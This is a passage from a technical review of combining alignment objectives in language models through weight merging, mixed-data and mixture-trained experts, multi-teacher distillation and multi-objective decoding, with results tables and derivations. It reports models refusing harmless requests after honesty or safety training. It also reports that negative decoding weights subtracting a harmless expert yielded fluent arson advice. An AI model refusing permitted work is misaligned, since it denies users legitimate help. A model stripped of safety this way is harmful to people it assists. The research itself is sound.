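Before any merging, the single-objective experts show which objectives conflict. The table gives the percentage change from the base model.

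| Expert | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpful | +1.45 | +2.80 | +11.65 |
| Llama, honest | +0.32 | +2.19 | −3.39 |
| Llama, harmless | +0.05 | −0.32 | +1.81 |
| Mistral, helpful | +1.87 | −2.52 | +1.81 |
| Mistral, honest | −2.69 | +4.87 | −5.21 |
| Mistral, harmless | +0.48 | −5.10 | +1.45 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that helpfulness training improves all three objectives, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. The claim about helpfulness holds only for Llama, because the Mistral expert trained for helpfulness became less honest.

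Honesty and harmlessness conflict in both models, but on Llama, harmlessness training lowered honesty by less than one question in 500. Honesty training raised the share of safe answers from 91.16% to 92.18% on Llama and from 78.07% to 83.98% on Mistral. The harmlessness score still fell because both models refused more harmless requests. Honesty training seems to have made the models more cautious in general, and the harmlessness score penalises excess caution.

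The choice of data also mattered a lot. The Llama expert trained on data rated for both helpfulness and harmlessness gained 9.68% without merging, a larger gain than eight of the 13 merges achieved. The same training made Mistral 2.35% worse overall, because its honesty score fell from 62.17 to 50.60.

### Tuning, compute and the choice of rule

The mixed-data models may have had less tuning than the experts. Yang and colleagues searched over four values of a DPO setting and two learning rates for the experts, and kept the best model for each data group. They describe trying different ratios and filters for the mixed-data models, but no similar search. The best settings for a large mixed dataset may well differ from those for a small one, so tuning the mixed-data models further could narrow RESM's lead, especially on Mistral.

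As one baseline, *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains a single model on data mixed in the same proportions as the merge weights, which gives both approaches the same balance between objectives.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares training on mixed data with merging experts, on both score and compute. It used reinforcement learning to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at five skills: maths, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. Training on all five together took 10,051 GPU-hours and gave an average score of 61.18. Training five experts took 15,779 GPU-hours, and the best weight merge, using TIES, scored 61.00. Mixing therefore matched merging with about 64% of the compute. When both approaches had 1,000 training steps in total, mixing scored 4.15 points higher.

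These skills mostly reinforced each other, so the result may not carry over to objectives that conflict. Mixing the data also had a drawback that the average score does not show. When the researchers asked each model to judge whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer, the model trained on mixed data scored 58.1 and the weight-merged model scored 82.3.

The same experiment suggests that much of TIES's advantage over plain averaging comes from shrinking the experts' changes less. Plain averaging, which reduces each of the five experts' changes to a fifth of their size, scored 53.74. Adding the task vectors with a scaling factor, which doesn't resolve sign conflicts, scored 60.22, close to the 61.00 for TIES.

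Singular-value methods don't always do well either. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they merged 12 versions of each model, task arithmetic raised average accuracy on general benchmarks by 1.02 points over the base model. TIES raised it by 0.13 points, and TSVM, a singular-value method, lowered it by 2.36.

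The TSVM merges ended up much further from the base model than the others, and Hitit and colleagues think this explains the loss. Their experts came from many sources and were trained in very different ways, while Yang and colleagues trained all of theirs with the same method. TSVM and RESM may need experts that are trained consistently.

### Adding safety to medical and financial models

A developer may also want to merge when a specialised model already exists but isn't safe. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) took two published experts built on Llama-3-8B, one for medicine and one for finance, and linearly merged each with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose aligned version. Both coefficients were 1, so each merged model kept the full changes from both sources. Smaller coefficients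 gave worse results. The merge took three to four minutes on one GPU.

The researchers compared this method, MergeAlign, with spherical interpolation between the two models and with training the domain experts further using DPO or ORPO. They averaged scores on five benchmarks for each domain and measured safety on 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Model | Medical score | Safe answers (%) | Financial score | Safe answers (%) |
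|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.37 | 67.80 | 74.47 | 79.70 |
| Aligned model | 58.07 | 99.30 | 70.84 | 99.30 |
| Expert with DPO | 59.45 | 68.52 | 70.42 | 68.48 |
| Expert with ORPO | 59.75 | 81.46 | 74.14 | 83.74 |
| Spherical interpolation | 62.20 | 95.46 | 73.24 | 96.25 |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 99.67 | 74.07 | 99.70 |

MergeAlign made the experts about as safe as the aligned model with almost no loss of domain performance. On 659 human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the medical model gave safe answers 98.33% of the time after merging, up from 29.74%. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the original expert listed methods, while the merged model warned that doing so was dangerous.

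The comparison with DPO and ORPO is uneven because those runs used low-rank adapters and only 7,000 preference examples, while MergeAlign reused all the alignment training that had gone into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Thakkar and colleagues ran ORPO on all the weights of the medical model, the share of safe answers rose to 89.55%, but the medical score fell to 58.58. The experiment is therefore good evidence for reusing a well-aligned model when one exists, but weaker evidence for choosing merging over equally thorough training.

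The tests also didn't measure needless refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the same model that answered only 27% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If the merged medical model inherited that tendency, it might refuse legitimate questions about poisons or overdoses and still score nearly 100% for safety.

The method didn't work for every kind of expert. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models, it made a coding expert safer with little effect on its coding, but it made a maths expert both less safe and worse at maths. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to changes in the weights. Using DARE to drop half the changes before the merge improved both results but didn't solve the problem.

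## Experts trained so that they can be merged

The merging rules covered so far are designed to limit the damage from combining experts that have already been trained. A developer who trains the experts can also make them easier to merge. The simplest way is to train each expert on some of the others' data, and Mixture-Trained Merging (MTM) uses a search to decide how much. The tests of MTM covered maths, code and instruction following, using models with 4 and 7 billion parameters that were fine-tuned only on examples. None of these objectives concerns safety or honesty, so the results are only indirect evidence about alignment.

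### Two ways that merging failed

MTM's developers first merged experts each trained on one kind of data. With Qwen3-4B-Base, shifting weight from the maths expert to the code expert lowered the merged model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from about 85 to below 50. Much of that fall is unsurprising, because the code expert alone scored only 53.85.

The researchers found better evidence of interference when they scored merges of all three experts across the whole range of coefficients. Accuracy was high when one expert had most of the weight and fell steeply as the weights became more equal. When the researchers trained the experts on mixed data instead, accuracy at similar weights was higher and varied less.

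In the other failure, one expert had learned to write out long reasoning before its answer ("think") and the other to answer directly ("no-think"). A merged model should follow whichever style the prompt asks for, but a linear merge of the two, both built on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, behaved almost the same way under both kinds of prompt. This case is closer to alignment than maths and code are, because the two experts had learned different ways to respond, as a helpful and a harmless expert do.

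The researchers attribute both failures to drift. Training on a single objective moves each expert away from the base model in a different direction, and if the experts move far enough apart, linear mode connectivity no longer holds. On this view, a better merging rule can help only to a limited extent, because the problem arises during training.

### Merge coefficients as a guide to data

MTM builds on *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which uses merging to choose how much maths, code, web text and instruction data to use in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Testing each candidate mixture with a full training run takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained one expert per kind of data for a short time, merged the experts in many proportions, and scored the merged models. They then used the best merge coefficients as the data proportions for one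 long run, and discarded the experts.

The argument for this shortcut compares a short run on mixed data with a merge of short separate runs. Write gₖ for the slope of the loss on data k at the base model, Hₖ for how that slope changes as the weights move, λₖ for the share of data k, and s for the learning rate times the number of steps. Then, approximately,

mixed = θ₀ − s Σₖ λₖgₖ + (s²/2) Σₖ Σⱼ λₖλⱼHₖgⱼ

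merged = θ₀ − s Σₖ λₖgₖ + (s²/2) Σₖ λₖHₖgₖ

The two agree except in the last term. For two kinds of data in equal shares, the difference works out to

mixed − merged = −(s²/8)(H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

The error from merging experts instead of training one model on mixed data is zero if both kinds of data push the weights in the same direction, and it grows with the square of the length of training. Merging therefore approximates mixing well when training is short or the objectives agree. The approximation is weakest for objectives like helpfulness and harmlessness, whose data can push the weights in opposite directions.

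Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion process each token. They ran full mid-training on 12 data mixtures, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking predicted from the merged models. MergeMix's chosen mixture scored an average of 58.4 on capability benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for one the company's data team tuned by hand and 54.2 for data in its natural proportions. The search used 20 billion training tokens, whereas ten full trial runs would have used 2 trillion. The same mixture also beat the hand-tuned one on a model with 16 billion parameters.

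### How Mixture-Trained Merging works

MergeMix ends with one data mixture and one model. MTM gives each expert its own mixture and merges the experts at the end. It works in rounds:

1. **Train:** starting from the current base model, train one expert (the researchers call it a branch) per objective. In the first round, each expert sees only its own data.
2. **Merge and score:** build merges with different coefficients and test each on every objective.
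3. **Promote:** make the merge with the best balance of scores the base model for the next round.
4. **Choose new mixtures:** for each objective, find the merge that does best on it without losing too much on the others, and turn its coefficients into the next data mixture for that expert.

The search in step 2 begins by testing each expert alone, an equal merge and some random merges. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the remaining merges to test. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and this model predicts how each objective will vary with the coefficients and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search next tests the coefficients expected to extend the Pareto frontier the most.

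Suppose that after the first round the best merge for maths gives 0.7 to the maths expert, 0.2 to the code expert and 0.1 to the instruction-following expert. The next maths expert trains on 70% maths, 20% code and 10% instruction data. In later rounds, the experts being merged have themselves trained on mixtures, so the new mixture is an average of the old ones:

new mixture for expert k = Σⱼ rₖⱼ × (old mixture for expert j)

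Here rₖⱼ is the share of expert j in the merge chosen for objective k. If the code and instruction experts each train on a mixture of 80% their own data and 10% each of the other two kinds, and the next maths merge has coefficients of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the maths expert's new mixture is 58% maths, 25% code and 17% instruction data. Averaging tends to make the mixtures more alike with each round, which should keep the experts closer together but leaves them less specialised.

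### What it gained

Each expert trained on 10,000 examples, whether they came from one dataset or several. The table shows Qwen's scores on MATH-500 and OLMo's scores on MBPP+, a set of coding problems. The linear merge used coefficients from a grid search.

| Model | Maths, Qwen 4B | Code, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths expert | 84.40 | 54.32 |
| Code expert | 53.85 | 63.67 |
| Instruction-following expert | 76.40 | 63.67 |
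| Linear merge | 83.10 | 64.55 |
| TIES | 83.07 | 63.05 |
| DARE with TIES | 81.67 | 59.26 |
| MergeMix | 80.35 | 62.17 |
| MTM, one round of mixtures | 82.45 | 62.35 |
| MTM, several rounds | 82.40 | 64.64 |

MTM with several rounds had the highest average over five benchmarks on both models. Its lead came mostly from instruction following, since on these two benchmarks it barely differed from the linear merge. TIES also did reasonably well overall, averaging 68.97 on Qwen and 60.56 on OLMo, compared with 58.17 and 51.97 for the code experts.

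These scores qualify the claim that merging single-objective experts fails. The linear merge scored only 1.3 points below the maths expert on MATH-500 and slightly above the code expert on MBPP+. The merged model may lose most of its maths ability if the coefficients are badly chosen, but a simple search found coefficients that avoided this.

The think and no-think experiment is stronger evidence for mixed data. A single model trained on both kinds of examples kept the two styles separate, while the linear merge did not. MTM also kept them separate, and its direct answers were shorter than the single model's, with accuracy at least as good when thinking. So most of the improvement over the linear merge came from training on both styles, and MTM added a smaller gain.

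MTM with several rounds took 0.70 of the experts' training budget on Qwen and 0.75 on OLMo. On Qwen, the researchers capped each round at half as many steps as the one before. MergeMix and one-round MTM took 2.0 times the budget because they train the experts first and then train again on mixtures. These figures leave out the compute needed to test each candidate merge. The full benchmark set has 3,006 problems, and the researchers used four answers to each, or about 12,000 answers per model. They ran evaluations on 16 GPUs and training on four.

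A developer may be able to do less searching by reusing the results of an earlier search. MTM's developers applied the mixtures and coefficients they had found on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to one with half a billion parameters. This gave an average score of 37.53, compared with 34.14 for an equal merge of single-objective experts and 33.37 for training on an equal mixture. However, the maths score was 32.00, compared with 37.00 for the equal merge.

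### Other ways to keep experts compatible

Shared data also helped in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), which, like MergeMix, uses merged models to predict how data mixtures will perform. Every expert's training included general data. Reducing that data to 25% lowered the correlation between predicted and actual results to 0.667, and removing it lowered the correlation further. Plain linear merging gave better predictions than TIES, DARE and three other merging rules.

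*MeRoTune* (2026) trains a pair of models for a planned merge ratio. When an Indonesian and a Japanese expert were trained for an equal merge, the merged models scored at least as well as TIES on every benchmark at all five ratios tested. TIES did poorly here, scoring 0.553 on a general-knowledge test, below the base model's 0.611. When the researchers varied the ratio during training to make the experts suit many ratios, the method no longer beat TIES consistently, which is discouraging for developers who want to adjust preference weights later.

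A developer can also merge repeatedly instead of once. In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026), doing this with task arithmetic on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 raised the average score from 0.263 to 0.351. Maths improved from 0.040 to 0.260, but the score on XSTest, the only safety benchmark in the average, fell from 0.440 to 0.350. Repeated merging with DARE also lowered the XSTest score, from 0.540 to 0.500. A single TIES merge averaged 0.365, higher than repeated merging with either task arithmetic or DARE.

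Keeping experts close together may not always be best. *Are we merging the right models* compares merging with random forests, which average many decision trees and work better when the trees differ. It recommends choosing the experts' training length and the merging rule together. In *Split the conflict, merge the gains*, Choi and Kim (2026) split a large mixture of instruction data according to which datasets conflict, train a model on each part, and merge the weights.

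### Mixing rewards instead of data

A developer who trains with reinforcement learning can apply the same idea to rewards. Unlike a rewarded soup, *Bone Soups* trains every expert on all the rewards, with one dominant. For three rewards and a dominant share of β, the first expert's reward is

h₁ = βR₁ + ((1 − β)/2)R₂ + ((1 − β)/2)R₃

and the other two follow the same pattern. The researchers choose β between 0.5 and 1 by comparing short training runs. If β is too close to an equal share, the experts come out nearly identical and merging them gives little control.

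A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows the benefit. The rewards are

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first expert is at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). If the two rewards count equally, the best model is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. A rewarded soup with equal coefficients gives (2, 0) and scores −3.5, because equal averaging doesn't account for how steeply the second reward changes with y. Bone Soup trains one expert on 60% R₁ and 40% R₂, and the other on 40% R₁ and 60% R₂. These experts are at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), which scores almost exactly −2.6.

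The comparison is a little unfair to the rewarded soup, because its developer could search for better coefficients. The best ones, about 0.29 and 0.71, give a score of −2.86, but even that merge of the two single-reward experts doesn't come as close as Bone Soup does.

Because the experts have trained on mixtures, the preference weights can no longer serve directly as merge coefficients. If B is the matrix of reward shares used in training and μ the user's preference weights, the coefficients are

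λ = B⁻¹μ

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a preference of 0.6 for the first reward selects the first expert alone. A preference of 0.8 gives coefficients of 2 and −1, so the developer doubles the first expert's weights and subtracts the second's. This still works well in the toy model, where it scores −2.30, compared with −2.82 for the rewarded soup and a best possible score of −2.24. In a real network, it moves the weights outside the range between the trained experts, where linear mode connectivity does not imply that the merged model will work well. A larger β reduces the need for negative coefficients but makes the experts more like those of an ordinary soup.

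The researchers tested the method on question answering, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and reported better trade-offs than earlier methods. The method gives up some of the independence that made separate training attractive, because every expert needs every reward model from the start, and adding an objective changes the reward for all of them.

### Merging in released models

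Companies have merged experts in models much larger than most of those in the research above. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters that Cohere built from six experts, one for safety and the others for code, maths, retrieving and using documents, multilingual text, and long documents.

Cohere merged expert models in two rounds. It first fine-tuned a general instruction-following model, trained six experts from that model on examples, and merged them. It then trained six new experts from the merged model with reinforcement learning or preference data, and merged those. For the second-round safety expert, it used pairs of better and worse answers.

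Both merges were linear. Staff chose the coefficients by hand, increasing an expert's weight where the merged model was weak and then testing small changes around the best candidate. Giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in that expert's area, but the losses elsewhere were much harder to predict. Cohere also tried spherical interpolation and task vectors but found no significant improvement.

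Cohere found "collisions", where one expert harmed others, by leaving one expert at a time out of the merge. Some came from differences as small as the style or formatting of data the experts shared. Cohere dealt with collisions by including a little data from other areas in each expert's training, much as MTM does. It concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than each expert's individual quality. This is useful support for MTM's approach at a larger scale than MTM's experiments, though it comes from engineering experience and not a controlled comparison.

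Cohere tracked about 500 metrics, so evaluating a merge took far more time and compute than making it. It also found that merging did not guarantee answers people liked, so it trained the merged model further on its best examples and on human preferences, partly to repair flaws introduced by merging. The headline scores for Command A come from this final model and don't isolate the effect of the merges.

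The more recent *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) reports scores for the merge itself. It presents Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks that involve files, tools and code. The team trained two experts from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Marathon expert was trained on long tasks, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing in fewer steps. The Sprint expert was trained on examples of a wider range of shorter tasks. The team used a plain average of the two experts' weights as the starting point for the final weights.

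Since the model is a mixture of experts, its files can store the same internal networks in different layouts. Before averaging the two models, the team converted them to one layout and checked that the matching parts were similar. The team would have stopped the merge if they weren't.

The merged model beat both experts on a test of command-line work and on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, where it scored 29.0. On WildClawBench, which has longer open-ended tasks, it scored 48.28, between the Marathon expert's 50.76 and the Sprint expert's 45.29. On Claw-Eval, another set of agent tasks, it did slightly worse than the better expert. A model merged by spherical interpolation did about as well on Claw-Eval but was worse at calling tools.

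The team then trained the merged model further with reinforcement learning. Claw-Eval rose from 79.2 to 82.2 and WildClawBench from 48.28 to 49.16, but AutomationBench fell from 29.0 to 27.6. The merge had balanced the two experts with almost no loss in performance, and the extra training shifted that balance towards long tasks. Both experts were trained to complete tasks, so Occamy-1.0 provides no evidence about merging a capable expert with a cautious one.

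### Distilling several teachers into one model

Many developers in 2026 combine experts by using each one as a teacher and training a single student model to imitate them all, instead of averaging the experts' weights. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student is trained on answers it generates itself.

As *Distill What You Trust* (2026) sets out the usual version, every training prompt has a label, such as maths or code, which determines its teacher. The student writes an answer. At each position in it, the teacher reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces the average difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by

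KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for each token, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a student answering the router-password question has only two possible openings and gives 0.6 to "First" and 0.4 to "Sorry". If a harmless teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 0.75, and training will make the student more likely to refuse. If a helpful teacher gives 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is zero and the student stays as it is.

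Distillation avoids the problem of conflicting weight changes because the student learns from the experts' behaviour, not their weights. The student can also be a different size from its teachers. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes training five 4-billion-parameter teachers, one for each domain, and distilling them into a 0.8-billion-parameter student. The student started from a merged model, so developers can combine merging with distillation.

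*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model meant to run on phones and similar devices. Its developers trained separate teachers for code, maths, knowledge and instruction following from a common base model, then distilled the four into one student. They chose distillation because reinforcement learning on all the domains together has to reconcile updates that may compete, and training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order.

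Much larger models are trained with this method too. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers by matching their probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven specialists that takes less compute, using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote.

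Unlike merging, distillation needs another full stage of training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that the student has to generate new answers throughout this stage, and for agent tasks it also has to act in a live environment. Training on the teachers' recorded answers avoids both, but the student then sees only situations that the teachers got into and may never learn to recover from its own mistakes.

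Distillation also does not guarantee that the student will learn equally well from every teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) focuses on fixing such imbalances among maths, code and instruction following.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the case closest to multi-objective alignment. Its developers trained one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilled both into one student. Each answer has a single teacher, chosen by task type. This prevents conflicting training signals on the same answer, but someone has to decide in advance which expert teaches each type of task. If a dangerous request comes up during a coding task, the safety-trained expert may have no influence on what the student learns from it.

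*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) identifies this as a general gap in existing methods, which refine what the student learns from its assigned teacher without checking whether that conflicts with what the other teachers can do. In the paper's own method, several teachers assess the same partial answer.

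## Multi-objective decoding: combining the outputs of experts

A developer can combine the experts' probabilities as the system writes each answer, instead of using them to train a student. Shi, Chen and colleagues call their version multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024). MOD multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them because of how developers usually train models on rewards.

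### Why multiply the probabilities

A model trained only to raise its reward often ends up writing text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the probabilities p(y) of whole answers y that maximise

Σ p(y)R(y) − β KL(p‖p₀)

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀ is the base model's probability distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the same measure of difference that distillation uses. Both PPO and DPO optimize this objective.

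At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This means that R(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A fully trained expert is therefore the base model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

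Solving the same equation for the reward gives, for expert i,

Rᵢ(y) = β log(pᵢ(y)/p₀(y)) + a constant

so the reward can be read off from the expert and the base model, without the original reward model. For a user with preference weights wᵢ, the reward to maximise is Σ wᵢRᵢ(y). Substituting it into the formula for the best model gives

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y) Πᵢ (pᵢ(y)/p₀(y))^wᵢ = Πᵢ pᵢ(y)^wᵢ

The base model cancels out because the preference weights sum to one, leaving the product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to its preference weight. This holds if the experts share a base model and a value of β, and each has reached its own optimum.

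Suppose an answer to the router-password question can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpful expert gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal preference weights, the products are

- **"Sure":** √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.283
- **"Sorry":** √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.424

Dividing each by their sum gives 0.4 and 0.6. If the system samples from these probabilities, it starts to comply in four runs in ten and to refuse in six. Equal weights don't make each answer moderately cautious. A user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one "Sure".

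Shi and colleagues avoid this by always taking the highest-scoring token. The system then always outputs "Sorry" at equal weights and "Sure" once the weight on helpfulness passes about 0.61.

The product is more useful when a compromise is available. Suppose there are three possible answers, which the base model considers equally likely. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, a refusal scores the reverse, and a partial answer scores 0.5 on both. With β at 0.2, the formula gives these probabilities:

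| Answer | Helpful expert (%) | Harmless expert (%) | Average (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 92 | <0.1 | 46 | 7 |
| Refusal | <0.1 | 92 | 46 | 7 |
| Partial answer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 86 |

Averaging two experts' probabilities keeps any output that either expert favours, while multiplying them keeps only outputs that neither rules out. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call these approaches coverage-seeking and consensus-seeking. On several text-generation tasks, they found that consensus-seeking combinations such as the product consistently did better than averaging.

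The compromise depends on the penalty. Without it, each expert would put all its probability on the answer that scores best on its own objective, and we could not tell from either expert that the partial answer was a good second choice. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a good compromise by combining only the weights or outputs of such experts.

### Going token by token

The formula applies to whole answers, and calculating Z would mean summing over every answer the model could write. To simplify the problem, Shi and colleagues look for a single high-scoring answer instead of sampling from the full distribution, and they build it greedily, choosing the token with the largest product at each step. In practice, they take a weighted average of the experts' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

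The greedy version ignores what comes next. Under the exact formula, the probability of a first word s is proportional to

Πᵢ pᵢ(s)^wᵢ × A(s), with A(s) = Σ Πᵢ pᵢ(c|s)^wᵢ

where the sum runs over every possible continuation c. A(s) is 1 if the experts agree completely about what follows s, and close to 0 if they would write entirely different things. Suppose that A is 0.9 after "Sorry", because refusals are much alike, and 0.3 after "Sure". The exact probability of "Sure" is then 0.18, not 0.4.

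Chan and colleagues show how large this error can get. They gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find people who were both. They compared the scores of 200 completions with those from a prompt that directly asked for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions, but only 0.090 when they multiplied token by token. The token-by-token product put too much probability on "a great guy", which starts with words that suit both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan".

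That is a toy example with a weak model. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had better results with the same approximation when they mixed an aligned model with its own base model to imitate training with a different β. The mixtures behaved very much like models they had retrained. The approximation probably works best when the mixed models would write similar text, which a helpful expert and a harmless expert are less likely to do in response to a dangerous request.

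Chan and colleagues reduce the error by writing several candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly dropping the ones that score poorly under the whole-answer formula. More candidates can improve the results, but each one requires more computation.

Imperfectly trained experts also introduce error. Shi and colleagues prove that the exact product falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C × L, in units of β. Here L is the largest gap between any expert's log-probability for an answer and its ideal value, and C is the largest KL distance between the base model and any expert or its ideal version. The bound is about 5L when C is 1 but almost 300L when C is 5, so the guarantee is weak for experts that have moved far from the base model.

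### Why averaging weights can miss the optimum

Rewarded soups are optimal when each reward falls with the squared distance from its expert's parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that this result doesn't extend to models trained with the usual KL penalty. For some networks, rewards and preference weights, no weighted average of the experts' parameters gives the best model.

The proof uses a network with two layers and three possible outputs. The base model gives each output the same probability, β is 1, and each of the three rewards is 1 for its own output and 0 for the others. Each expert has a weight of 1 in its own position in both layers. The network multiplies these two weights, so the expert's own output gets a logit of 1.

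Merging scales both layers, so an expert with a coefficient of 0.5 gives its output a logit of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general, coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ give logits of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best model needs logits that rise in steps of 1/3. The smallest such logits that merging can produce are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but these require coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39 instead of 1. Averaging the experts' logits using the preference weights gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3 directly.

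The theorem shows that a loss can occur, but the loss may be small. In this example, the best probabilities for the three outputs are 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. A soup that uses the preference weights as coefficients gives 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, which is fairly close. If the experts differ only in a final linear layer, merging and MOD give the same model.

Shi and colleagues also tested a more extreme case, in which they flipped the signs of two attention matrices in each of the last two layers of one expert. The signs cancel when the layer multiplies the matrices together, so the expert's outputs stayed the same. Merging it with another expert then worked noticeably worse, while MOD was unaffected. Experts fine-tuned from one base are unlikely to differ in this way, so the example illustrates what merging relies on more than how often it fails.

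### How well it works

Most of Shi and colleagues' experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and compared MOD with a rewarded soup. On Reddit summaries, MOD's frontier was generally above those of the soup and of models trained on weighted rewards. For an assistant trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, MOD beat the soup on every pairing of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but weighted-reward training balanced harmlessness with humour better than MOD did.

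In the best-known result, which combines all three objectives at equal weights, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the soup's (0.44 to 0.39). The percentage means little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, and adding 1 to every score would shrink the gain to under 4%. MOD scored higher on harmlessness (0.50 to 0.22) and humour (0.67 to 0.46) but lower on helpfulness (0.15 to 0.49).

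MOD had a higher weighted score than the soup for seven of the ten sets of preference weights. The soup scored higher for the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. The researchers used the preference weights as the soup's coefficients, so searching for better coefficients might have narrowed the gap.

MOD can also combine models of different sizes, which weight merging can't do. Shi and colleagues used three models from the TÜLU family: a 7-billion-parameter model for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. The table gives scores for reasoning, maths, toxicity (lower is better) and coding. The weights are in the order coding, safety, general.

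| Model | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.68 |
| Safety expert, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General expert, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| MOD (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| MOD (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 52.96 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

Shi and colleagues report that the last combination cut toxicity to nearly zero and improved the other scores by 7.9% to 33.3% compared with the coding expert, the smallest of the three. Compared with the best single model for each test, the combination was better at reasoning and coding but worse on maths and toxicity. At equal weights, the coding score fell below those of all three experts, so mixing outputs doesn't prevent interference. The theory fits this case less well because models of different sizes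 have different base models, which don't cancel out.

Another experiment used negative weights. With a weight of 2 on the helpful expert and −1 on the harmless one, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96, and the system gave a user fluent advice on burning down a house. With weights of 3 and −2, a rewarded soup only repeated a single word. MOD's robustness is a drawback here, since anyone who has both experts can make a more harmful system without any training.

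### Guiding one model with small reward models

MOD runs every expert for every token, so using two full-size models doubles both decoding time and memory, as Liu and colleagues note. They also tried merging the weights, which avoided this overhead but gave worse results.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main model unchanged and guides it with reward models that can be much smaller. An ordinary reward model scores complete answers, so using one to choose the next token requires finishing the answer for every candidate token. GenARM's reward model is a language model, and its reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. It is trained on pairs of answers to give the better answer in each pair a higher sum. It can then score every possible next token in a single pass.

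With one reward model rᵢ per objective, the probability of the next token s is

p(s) ∝ p₀(s) Πᵢ rᵢ(s)^(αᵢ/β)

where αᵢ is the weight on objective i. This is still a product of language models' probabilities, but only p₀ has to be large. With a main model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, GenARM took 7.28 seconds to write 128 tokens. A method that partly completes the answer for each candidate took 130.53 seconds.

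Xu and colleagues tested GenARM by guiding Alpaca-7B with two reward models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the guided model's answers to 500 prompts with the unguided model's. GenARM's trade-off frontier was better than a rewarded soup's and about as good as weighted-reward training's. The same 7-billion-parameter reward models also steered a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca between the two objectives.

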